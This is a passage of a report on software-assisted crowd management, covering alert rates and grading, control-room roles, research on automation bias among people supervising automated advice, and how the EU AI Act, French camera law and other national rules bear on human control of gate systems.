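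The main references today are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their limits for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
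| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Far from this split |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the result.

At the Cannes film festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms over 13 days, with one police officer on duty at a time. The average was about 20 alarms every ten minutes, day and night, which is twice the threshold for an alarm flood. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and intervene. SNCF had 1,552 alerts over 56 days, about 28 a day, and needed no extra staff to handle them.

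The IChemE Safety Centre warns that these limits come from large process plants and that other industries must adjust them. Crowd managers probably need lower limits, because they also answer radios and because an alert with six minutes left cannot wait for a ten-minute job to finish. An average that looks acceptable can also hide a period with too many alerts. The middle setting in the earlier example gives 33 alerts in five hours, or about one every nine minutes, but if 22 of them come in the half-hour after the match, the rate in that period is more than seven every ten minutes.

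### Grading alerts

Staff can cope with a sensitive threshold if most of its alerts do not interrupt the crowd manager. The example station could use these levels:

| Level | Trigger | Presentation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Average density passes 2 people per m² | Colour on the map, no sound | None required |
| Check | Limit possible within eight minutes | Short sound for the control-room operator | Open the camera view and ask a steward |
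| Decide | Limit possible within six minutes | Distinct sound for the crowd manager | Approve, change or reject the proposed action |
| Emergency | Density at the limit, or a report of people struggling to breathe | Alarm for the crowd manager and deputy | Hold arrivals further away, clear the exits and send staff |

The check comes early so the crowd manager has a steward's report when the decision is due. A notice requires no action, so it is not an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the latest edition of the British guide, likewise treats alarms separately from alerts, events and prompts.

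If the 33 alerts followed the recommended split, about 26 would be checks, five would need a decision and two would be emergencies. If half of a venue's alerts are classed as emergencies, either the venue is extremely dangerous or the alert levels are badly assigned.

### Grouping alarms from one cause

A cancelled train can fill the platform, stairs, concourse and forecourt within minutes. If each camera sends its own alert, the crowd manager receives a dozen and has to work out that they have one cause. At the Maha Kumbh, alerts "from every junction" may have created this problem on a much larger scale. The IChemE Safety Centre says a common fault is giving similar priority to alarms for causes and alarms for their effects.

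The software should group the alerts under one entry, "22:10 cancelled", and list the affected places below it in order of time left. Grouping can hide a separate emergency, such as somebody collapsing on the stairs during the same ten minutes. A new place or a higher alert level should therefore always make a new sound, even inside an existing group.

Repeated alerts about the same crowd need similar treatment. RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same camera and area. It kept the gap short to avoid missing anything important, but a crowd that stays for 20 minutes could still trigger about 40 alerts. Keeping one alert open and updating its numbers would be better.

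### Delays, gaps and muting

Like gates, alerts need a gap between two thresholds, in this case one for starting and a lower one for clearing. Without the gap, they can appear and disappear repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. If the true density is 3 people per m² and the count can be 10 per cent out either way, readings will range from 2.7 to 3.3. An alert that starts at 3 should therefore clear only below 2.7.

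A short delay also filters out brief peaks, but it leaves less time to act. A one-minute delay is reasonable for a check with eight minutes left. A report of someone struggling to breathe should have no delay.

Individual faulty cameras can cause many of the unwanted alerts. SNCF had to correct its April 2024 statistics because a vandalised camera had distorted them. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends dealing first with the sources of the most frequent alerts, because this brings a large improvement for little work. Until somebody repairs a faulty camera, staff should be able to mute its alerts for a fixed time, which process engineers call shelving. French operators wanted to do this themselves but could not without a representative of the interior ministry. Any muted area should appear on the map as unmonitored, with a countdown until its alerts return.

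### When an alert goes unanswered

At RATP, staff in a separate room checked each alert, in pairs if they were unsure, and called the security control room if they thought it needed a response. During the Olympics, only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts reached the control room. But a second step takes time, and the staff filtering alerts need to know how much remains before the limit. With six minutes left, a two-minute discussion in the first room would use all the time allowed for checking and approval.

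An unanswered decision alert should go to the deputy after 15 seconds, like any other urgent request. A check alert can wait longer, perhaps a minute, but should move up a level as soon as the time left falls to six minutes, whether or not anyone has opened it. Otherwise an alert could stay in the wrong person's list while the concourse fills.

Pressing "accept" should stop the sound but leave the alert open. Suppose the crowd manager agrees to reduce entry to 120 people a minute, which should take effect within two minutes. If the concourse is still gaining 80 people a minute after three minutes, a gate may be stuck, or a steward may have let people through a side door. The alert should then sound again and show the updated time left before the limit is reached, with the message "entry has not fallen". It should close only when the measured density has stopped rising and the forecast no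 longer reaches the limit.

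## Who does what in the control room and on the ground

If the crowd manager orders a reduction in entry and the number of people coming in does not fall, one person has to walk to the gate and another has to decide what to do if the gate is stuck. A venue that adds software to its control room adds it to a team that already has its own way of dividing this work.

### How crowd managers work

*On current crowd management practices and the need for increased situation awareness* (Martella, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with ten senior experts from ten Dutch organisations, including crowd managers from two large railway stations, a stadium and the police, and the head of a company that builds barriers. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers asked for concrete stories rather than general opinions. They divided the transcripts into 241 statements and grouped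 these by theme, without a hypothesis to test.

The managers estimated that planning took about 90 per cent of their effort. They wrote what-if scenarios in advance, then judged during the event which one was unfolding and carried out the prepared response. Success depended mainly on the team's experience and skill, with little or no help from technology. But even experienced planners tended to prepare for scenarios that were too optimistic or too pessimistic, and found it hard to foresee situations they had never been in. Haghani, Coughlan and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap for the future of crowd safety research and practice*, add that many practitioners learn mainly on the job, which could be very dangerous.

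Most information during an event came from stewards and people watching cameras. It travelled by radio, by telephone or face to face, but mobile phones worked badly in dense crowds. The police, the city and the railway each collected data the others could have used, such as how many people were heading for the station, but shared little of it.

The managers wanted predictions, above all an estimate of how soon an area would be overcrowded. Four of them asked for a map of flows and expected densities. One wanted a "traffic light" that would control which groups could move, where and when. But the managers had rejected existing tools as incomplete or inaccurate, so they may well be somewhat suspicious of a new system.

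All ten interviewees worked in the Netherlands, and Martella and colleagues advise against treating their answers as ground truth until somebody has observed control rooms at work. The interviews are also about a decade old. Sensors have spread since then, but Duives (2025), in *Crowd management solutions*, reports that few systems recommend interventions, let alone carry them out. Most show a dashboard, and an analyst has to work out what it means for safety. During the King's Day celebrations in Emmen, for example, 15 sensors measured crowd density on a 100-by-50-metre square, and the crowd management team decided how to respond.

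### The roles

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes between overseers who know the subject well enough to judge whether an output makes sense and those who have learned to recognise when the AI is failing. A control room needs both. In the division below, the crowd manager is the first kind and the system operator is the second. A small venue can combine some of these roles, but whoever decides about the gates should not also be watching 20 cameras or restarting a server.

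| Role | Sees | May decide | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd manager, with a deputy | Alerts, forecasts, live pictures and stewards' reports for the whole site | Closures, announcements and other actions that need approval | Each decision, its reason and its end point |
| System operator | Data quality, the forecast's assumptions, real device positions | Change a sign back; switch the system to advice only when its data are doubtful | Frozen counts, unmonitored areas, commands that had no effect |
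| Camera operator | Live pictures | Which cameras to open; raise an alert the software has missed | What the picture shows, especially if it contradicts the software |
| Field supervisor | One area and the stewards in it | Where the stewards stand | Staff available, time to reach a place, areas left uncovered |
| Steward | The people nearby, including their faces | Fix the entry rate at a gate; stop a device that is about to hurt somebody | Queues, distress, blocked routes, any gate opened by hand |
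| Police liaison | Police radio; crowds and disorder outside | Police matters only, within the police command | Cordons and road closures, before they begin |
| Rail liaison | Train positions and cancellations | Nothing about gates; passes requests to the railway | Delays as soon as the railway knows of them |
| Technical support | Equipment, network and software faults | Repairs that leave all limits unchanged | Restarts, and which devices they affect |

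Software can disrupt a team's communication even when it works perfectly. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where automating some tasks can upset the division of labour if designers ignore the shared objects people use to coordinate. In a crowd control room, a camera operator who calls out "east stairs filling" tells everyone. If the software shows this only on the crowd manager's screen, the police liaison may not know about it when an officer outside suggests sending more people that way. The main alerts should therefore appear on a screen the whole room can see, and the crowd manager should announce decisions aloud.

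*Drishti AI-Event Guardian* proposes software that also directs guards to specific zones. These instructions should go first to the field supervisor, who may know that two of the guards listed as available are looking after someone who has fainted.

It can be unclear who is responsible for people outside the gates. GCMA's *Field Guide to Crowds*, a collection of essays by people who work in crowd safety, describes this problem in the streets around British venues. London's Metropolitan Police says that public safety at an event is one of the organiser's main responsibilities, but not the police's first. Landowners rarely accept responsibility for people who are only passing through. The report on the disorder at Wembley before the Euro 2020 final recommended that the police, local government and the events industry agree on who is accountable for the areas outside venues. Metering deliberately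 makes people wait in these areas, so the operator needs to put a named person in charge of the forecourt before giving the software any control over the gates.

### Stopping a show, holding a train and overruling the system

The same collection contains a first-hand account of a show that started late for safety reasons. In 1986 Steve Lemon was production manager for an Ozzy Osbourne tour. Shortly before Osbourne was due on stage, the promoter's representative fetched Lemon to look at the crowd, which was swaying like water. Lemon put the density in the first 30 metres at more than 7 people per m². He wanted the representative or the DJ to speak to the audience. The representative answered that the speaker had to be someone with the artist, and that the DJ was too drunk or drugged to do it.

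Lemon had the music switched off and told the audience that Osbourne would not come out until the problem was solved. He asked people further back to take five steps backwards. Nobody moved until he began counting the steps in German, French and Spanish. After a few minutes the pressure at the front had eased enough to start the show. Lemon later wrote that he did not know when he would have acted if nobody had fetched him.

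Two people with some authority had each expected somebody else to speak. A plan should therefore name who can stop or delay the show and who will tell the audience, as these may be different people. The crowd manager and the named member of the production team should each be able to stop the show without the other's consent. A steward at the front barrier does not need that power but needs a direct line to somebody who has it, because a message that passes through three people may arrive too late.

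The railway's traffic controllers should keep making the decisions about trains, since a train held in one place can block others and strand passengers elsewhere. The crowd manager can make a request through the rail liaison but must state its purpose. Holding a train at the platform lets more people board. Holding one outside a full station stops its passengers from adding to the crowd, but it also delays the train that people in the station are waiting for. In the example concourse, three minutes without departures would add 600 people instead of 240. The rail liaison should say how a request will affect departures before the railway acts on it.

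The crowd manager may overrule any recommendation or automatic action, but not the interlocks that release escape doors. The crowd manager should be able to lower a density limit at once, but raising one during an event should require the deputy's agreement and a written reason, because the temptation to raise it is greatest when the site is filling up.

Duives notes that in a riot the police may take over completely from the crowd managers. The system should then only give advice until somebody has told the new commander what it controls. Otherwise it might open a gate onto a street that the police have just closed.

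### Stewards' reports as evidence

Duives lists several ways an automatic system could go wrong without detecting it. Its sensors might miss people under umbrellas and report a nearly empty square. It might have no information about a violent demonstration heading through the city, or it might manage one area well while a huge queue forms outside the metro station. A steward could see any of these. Lemon recognised the danger in 1986 partly because people's eyes were open but no longer looking at the stage, which a density map would not show.

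Stewards also make mistakes, because they estimate by eye and cannot see far in a dense crowd. Treating their reports as equal to sensor data means that neither source can override the other without a check. If a steward reports that the forecourt is packed while the software shows 1.5 people per m², the system should keep the last entry rate while the camera operator looks and a second steward reports. This should take no more than a minute. A report of people struggling to breathe needs no second source.

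Radio reports from staff on the ground must also be entered in the system. The camera operator or an assistant can record each one with a place, a time and a standard description, such as "moving freely", "standing" or "being pushed". It should then appear on the map as prominently as a camera alert. If reports are made only by radio, the log will contain only sensor data, and a reviewer may conclude that the crowd manager ignored the only evidence available.

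### What supervising automation does to people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both in clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a crowd manager closes a gate although a steward has said the forecourt is full. In an omission error, a person fails to act because no alert has come, as when nobody checks the stairs.

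A related problem is that people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on industrial plants and cockpits. People are very bad at watching for rare events, and their attention has been elsewhere when they suddenly have to take over.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. When automation did more of the work, performance was better and workload was lower as long as the automation worked, but performance and situation awareness were worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

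In the meta-analysis, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after people had to take over by hand (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. The first two correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the experiments that compared software that only analyses a situation with software that also selects an action. For a crowd manager, that is the step from a density map to a recommended gate setting. However, the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both with students.

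Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and that those four give little support to the effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the effect on licensed nuclear power crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator with several degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews were no worse at handling failures.

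Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in this test was a valve that did not close, while the automated support kept working. The awareness test had crews identify the important readings rather than report their values. There may have been too few crews to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. In their answer, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the nuclear researchers maintain their doubts.

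In crowd management, each side may be right about a different kind of failure. A stuck turnstile is like the valve in the nuclear experiment, which suggests that good software need not make staff worse at dealing with such faults. A frozen camera count is a failure of the support itself, so the student experiments are a better guide to it, even though a student with a few hours' training is a poor stand-in for somebody who has managed crowds for 20 years.

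### Professionals who receive AI advice

Newer studies look at AI advice, mostly in medicine. Their results vary a lot, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Some of the worst figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

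Intensive-care doctors did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Each of 38 doctors treated six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They first stated which doses they would give, then saw a recommendation, and then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry it out. They stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones.

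The doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. That probably explains much of the difference from the radiologists. Crowd managers would have a minute, and some errors would be subtle. They would probably notice a recommendation to close every gate to an empty concourse, but they could easily miss that a recommended entry rate of 160 people a minute should be 120.

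The doctors also rejected 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, which matters for crowd systems. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, five of them unsafe. If its users responded as these doctors did, they would reject about four of the unsafe ones and about 28 of the 95 safe ones. A doctor who rejects a sound recommendation can usually choose another reasonable dose, but a crowd manager who rejects one to slow the gates may let the concourse fill up.

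*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. This is a particular concern for forecasts, because nobody can check them on camera. Explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, so they are not a dependable remedy.

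Air traffic control resembles crowd management in that a team supervises moving traffic in real time. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, their tools are not always dependable, but the work is still safe because the controllers know where each tool fails and how to work around it. They learn this through daily use and from colleagues on the same shift. Most crowd managers would need much longer to learn it, since they might use a system for only a few hours at each event.

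### Keeping people able to judge the system

An obvious precaution is to have people form their own judgement before they see the advice. Festor and colleagues had every doctor in their experiment do this, so the results cannot show how much it helped. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors did not look at the patient's monitor or chart any more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they were probably comparing the advice with a view they already held. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions interfaces that make people think first as one way to reduce overreliance.

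In a control room, a decision alert could first show the live picture and the trend, then reveal the proposed action after the crowd manager has tapped "wait", "slow" or "close". This would take a few seconds of the minute allowed for approval, and it is not worth doing in an emergency.

Regular manual operation is meant to prevent the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing a system wears down the skills that overseeing requires. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the same case for pathologists, who may lose their eye for unusual blood samples if AI handles the routine ones. Both are arguments rather than measurements, but the risk seems greater in crowd management because managers get so little practice. If three crowd managers share a stadium's 30 large events a year, each works ten. Running every fifth event without recommendations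 would give each manager two events of manual practice a year. The software could keep running in the background, with the system operator ready to warn the manager if a limit came close.

Training should also include cases where the system is wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. Drills with planted errors, which *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes, can then show whether people have learned to catch the system's mistakes.

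Limits on workload have somewhat better support. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that complacency gets worse when people juggle several tasks. People in a control room therefore check automation least when they are busy, which is also when they most want its help. The paper proposes selecting some automatic decisions for compulsory human review. For a controller that makes 960 gate changes in two hours, reviewing one in a hundred would mean about ten short checks. The system operator should do these so that the crowd manager can concentrate on larger decisions. Nobody has yet shown that such reviews work for crowds.

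The case for careful handovers comes more from accidents than from experiments. At the Love Parade, the police changed shifts just as conditions were getting worse. No crowd manager should hand over in the half-hour before or after a peak. At other times, the outgoing and incoming managers should overlap for about ten minutes. The outgoing manager should go through the current restrictions and when each ends, the muted cameras, any actions awaiting a decision and anything the system has got wrong that evening. The incoming manager should then repeat the situation aloud, which quickly reveals any misunderstanding.

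People who override the system also need protection. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, they must know that they may override it, and doing so must not harm their careers when their employer measures throughput. Stations and stadiums measure throughput, and a crowd manager whose bonus depends on getting 22,000 people home within an hour has a reason to leave the gates open. The operator should judge decisions by what the crowd manager could know at the time. It should also review a random sample of accepted recommendations along with the overrides, because people will soon stop overriding if only overrides lead to an interview with their boss.

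### When the overseer is there to take the blame

Critics of human oversight suspect that the overseer is mainly there to be held responsible when something goes wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* supports part of this criticism. An overseer may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel.

In some arrangements, the person overseeing the system lacks real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for such control: the system must respond to the person's reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A crowd manager who has ten seconds to approve a closure, and no steward outside to ask, cannot understand the system's behaviour well enough to meet the second condition. Most of the responsibility belongs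 to whoever set the time limit and saved money by not posting a steward.

Removing the crowd manager would not solve this, because the system would still mistake a crowd under umbrellas for an empty square, and nobody would be there to notice. It is better to record the earlier decisions as carefully as those made on the night. The log should name who set each density limit, who accepted the rate of missed detections and who approved the number of stewards. It should also record what the crowd manager's screen showed at each approval.

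The crowd manager also needs the right to refuse the arrangement before the doors open. If two stewards are missing from the forecourt or a camera is down, they should be able to switch the system to advice only for the evening, or delay opening, without asking the sales department. An operator who will not grant that right should not name the crowd manager as the person in control.

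## What law and standards require of human control

Few laws give a crowd manager the right to overrule the system they supervise. The European Union's AI Act lists in detail what an overseer must be able to do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and most crowd-control systems probably fall outside that class. France is much stricter about software that analyses public camera images, allowing it only to raise alerts. Operators' older duties to keep the public safe also apply, whether a person or a program closes the gate.

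### Article 14 of the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the July 2026 changes marked. Article 14, on human oversight, did not change.

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider could easily foresee a crowd manager accepting every recommendation in the rush after a match.

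Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, a provider could build in a three-minute limit on closures and specify that the venue must post a steward in the forecourt.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

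| Point | Ability | At the example station |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know which areas have no camera; see that a count has frozen |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Practise with recommendations that are wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | See that "6 to 11 minutes" assumes the next train runs |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Switch to advice only; reopen a gate |
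| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the software while the gates keep their last entry rate |

Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so software that adjusts an entry rate within set limits could comply. Allowing a person ten seconds to veto a closure is more doubtful, because it meets the wording of point (d) but leaves too little time to oversee the closure "effectively", as paragraph 1 requires. A switch that only cuts the power does not satisfy point (e) if the entrance opens when it loses power.

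Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A crowd manager who needs the sales department's permission to delay opening the doors does not have that authority.

### Is a crowd controller high-risk?

Some controllers are not AI under the Act, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that closes a gate at 1,200 people and reopens it at 1,000 would probably not qualify as AI, although the camera software that counts the people probably would. This distinction makes little sense for safety, since the gate can do the same harm whether or not its controller is AI.

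Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk. For infrastructure, it covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention stations, stadiums or crowds, but extra functions can bring a crowd system onto the list. A controller that also changes the traffic lights outside a stadium could come under road traffic. Annex III also covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police and ambulances. Showing these calls on the crowd map probably would not make a system high-risk, but ranking them might. Searching the crowd for faces would also put a system on the list.

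An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an assessment by an independent body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider determines that purpose. Software used solely for efficiency or convenience does not qualify.

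A vendor might therefore describe its gate controller as "flow optimisation". That label should not exempt it, because the amendment also covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a concourse can overfill because the crowd count has stopped updating, the software meets that test however the vendor describes it.

The AI system must still be part of a regulated product, so whether Article 14 applies depends on the device. Lifts have their own directive, and an AI safety component in a lift could come fully under Article 14. That directive excludes escalators, which are machinery. Powered gates and turnstiles are generally machinery too. A wireless sign is radio equipment, but under the amendment an independent assessment doesn't count if it concerns only radio interference that doesn't affect safety.

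The amendment moved machinery to Section B of the Act's product list, so Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will not, in principle, need separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. Section B also includes the law on rail interoperability, which covers station entrances and platforms.

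Software that runs in a control room and sends commands to gates from several manufacturers is harder to classify. It arguably counts as part of the gates, because it moves them and its failure can injure people. But machinery law mainly protects people from the machine, such as a gate that closes on somebody's arm, whereas the danger in a full forecourt comes from other people. This narrower reading seems more natural, and it would leave the most powerful part of the system outside both sets of rules. An operator should ask the vendor for its classification in writing, with reasons.

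### When the European rules apply

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's bans and its duty on staff knowledge of AI, which the amendment has since softened |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |
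| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, no operator is legally required to comply with Article 14. A separate duty already covers ordinary crowd software. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who use their systems, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

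The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has its own AI rules. Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Machine-learning safety components with such behaviour need an independent assessment. Manufacturers can argue about whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before they sell it. These rules start to apply more than a year and a half before the deadline for the additional requirements.

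Those additional requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among those rules, so a manufacturer may have to build an escalator controller that people can oversee, while the station has no duty under these rules to employ somebody competent to oversee it.

Older models are also exempt. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new rules. A stadium could therefore buy a lift controller in 2031 that the AI Act treats as a 2028 product. Any significant design change ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities lose it in August 2030.

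### Could an alert close a gate in France?

In France, a venue may use software to analyse images from cameras in public places only if a law specifically authorises it. Conseil d'État's *Nice* describes a ruling by the country's highest administrative court on software that looked for illegally parked cars outside schools. French law allows cameras in public places but does not mention automatic analysis of their images, and the court did not accept this omission as permission.

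Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023) provided the legal basis for the French trial at large events. The software may only detect predetermined events in real time and signal them so that the security services can act. It may not use facial recognition, link automatically to other systems that process personal data, or serve by itself as the basis for a decision about an individual. It must remain under the permanent control of the people who operate it.

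These conditions almost certainly prevent an alert about density from closing a gate by itself, although the ban on individual decisions alone might not, because a closed gate affects everybody. A command to a gate is a result other than an alert, and a connection to a gate that reads personal tickets may also be a prohibited link. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains that authorised staff always check each alert and decide what to do before any action.

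A French court would probably not accept a vendor's argument that its camera software only sends a signal and that a second program closes the gate. The law is meant to prompt people to act, and this arrangement would defeat that purpose. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) upheld the camera provisions partly because of the safeguards that keep the software under human control, and it attached reservations on how authorities must apply the provisions. Approve-first is easier to defend if the person who checks the alert then gives a separate command to the gate.

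Article 10 concerns images from cameras and drones. It would not prevent turnstiles from limiting entry based on their own counts, provided the operator complied with the other rules on data and safety. A French station could therefore automate metering with turnstile counts, but a controller that used camera or drone images could only raise alerts, even though the images give a better view of the crowd.

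The law requires a person to decide whether to act on an alert, but it does not require anyone to look for dangers the system misses. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the national railway has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

### The French extension

The trial's original legal permission ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in a transport security law, but the constitutional court struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it was unrelated to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). A law of 20 March 2026 on the next Winter Olympics restored the trial until the end of 2027, according to the Assemblée nationale.

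The "Ripost" law on public order has since extended it again. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported that the court upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, and Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported that it then appeared in the official journal. Article 50 now allows the software until 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The campaign group opposes the technology and argues that a trial this long is not really an experiment.

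The extension also covers more places. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government's July version, added political events such as summits, and buildings and public places that the interior minister would list because they are exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety. It kept the restriction to detecting and signalling.

Sources differ on how long a permit can last at the newly listed places. The July amendment allowed a renewable three-month permit where the risk was exceptional, and one lasting as long as the camera permit where the risk was permanent. La Quadrature du Net says the final law allows three months, renewable while the threat lasts. Before planning a permanent system, an operator should check the law's published article and the minister's list, which was still unknown in September.

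### Operators' duties in Britain, the United States and South Korea

British law regulates safety outcomes more than the software itself. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Large sports grounds also need a safety certificate under the Safety of Sports Grounds Act 1975, which can limit the number of spectators. Railway safety regulations from 2006 require whoever manages a station to maintain a safety management system. None of these laws has an equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, but an operator who lets software close a gate without considering the effect on the street outside could breach the general duty in the 1974 Act.

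The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will require premises within its scope that expect 200 people or more to have procedures for evacuation and lockdown. The government has said these duties will begin in April 2027 at the earliest. A lockdown can shut the same doors that a crowd plan needs open, so the crowd software must track whether one is in force.

The United States has no general federal law on crowd safety. The federal duty to provide a safe workplace protects employees rather than visitors, so most rules come from state and local codes. Where a state or city has adopted it, the Life Safety Code normally requires one trained crowd manager for every 250 people in places of assembly, and software cannot replace any of these managers. An arena with 20,000 visitors would need 80, although the local authority can accept fewer in some circumstances.

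South Korea amended its Framework Act on the Management of Disasters and Safety after the Itaewon crush. Since July 2024, the Act has listed crowd accidents as a type of disaster and made local governments responsible for safety planning at festivals without an organiser. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI. That category includes AI used in important functions of transport facilities, so it may cover a station's gate controller more directly than the European list does.

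### Who answers after an accident

Several people and companies can be responsible for the same accident. The operator is responsible for how it ran the venue, the vendor for a defective product, and the crowd manager for their own negligence. A contract can divide the cost between the companies, but it cannot transfer the operator's criminal liability to a vendor.

The criminal cases after Hillsborough show that responsibility can lie with whoever planned the entrance. A jury acquitted the police commander, David Duckenfield, of gross negligence manslaughter in 2019. The football club's former secretary, Graham Mackrell, was convicted that year of a health and safety offence over the turnstile arrangements and fined £6,500. With an automated gate, responsibility might similarly lie with the manager who approved the density limits months before the event.

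In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If a product lacks a mandatory safety feature meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts this. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a missing override could therefore lead a court to presume a defect, but only if the system is high-risk.

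### What the engineering standards add

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, level 1 means it fails less than one time in ten, and level 2 less than one in a hundred.

Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command at one event in 50. A stadium with 30 large events a year would have 0.6 such commands a year. A separate limiter at level 1 would let through fewer than

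0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 a year,

or one in about 17 years. At level 2, the interval would be about 170 years. This works only if the limiter has its own sensor, since a frozen camera count would otherwise mislead both.

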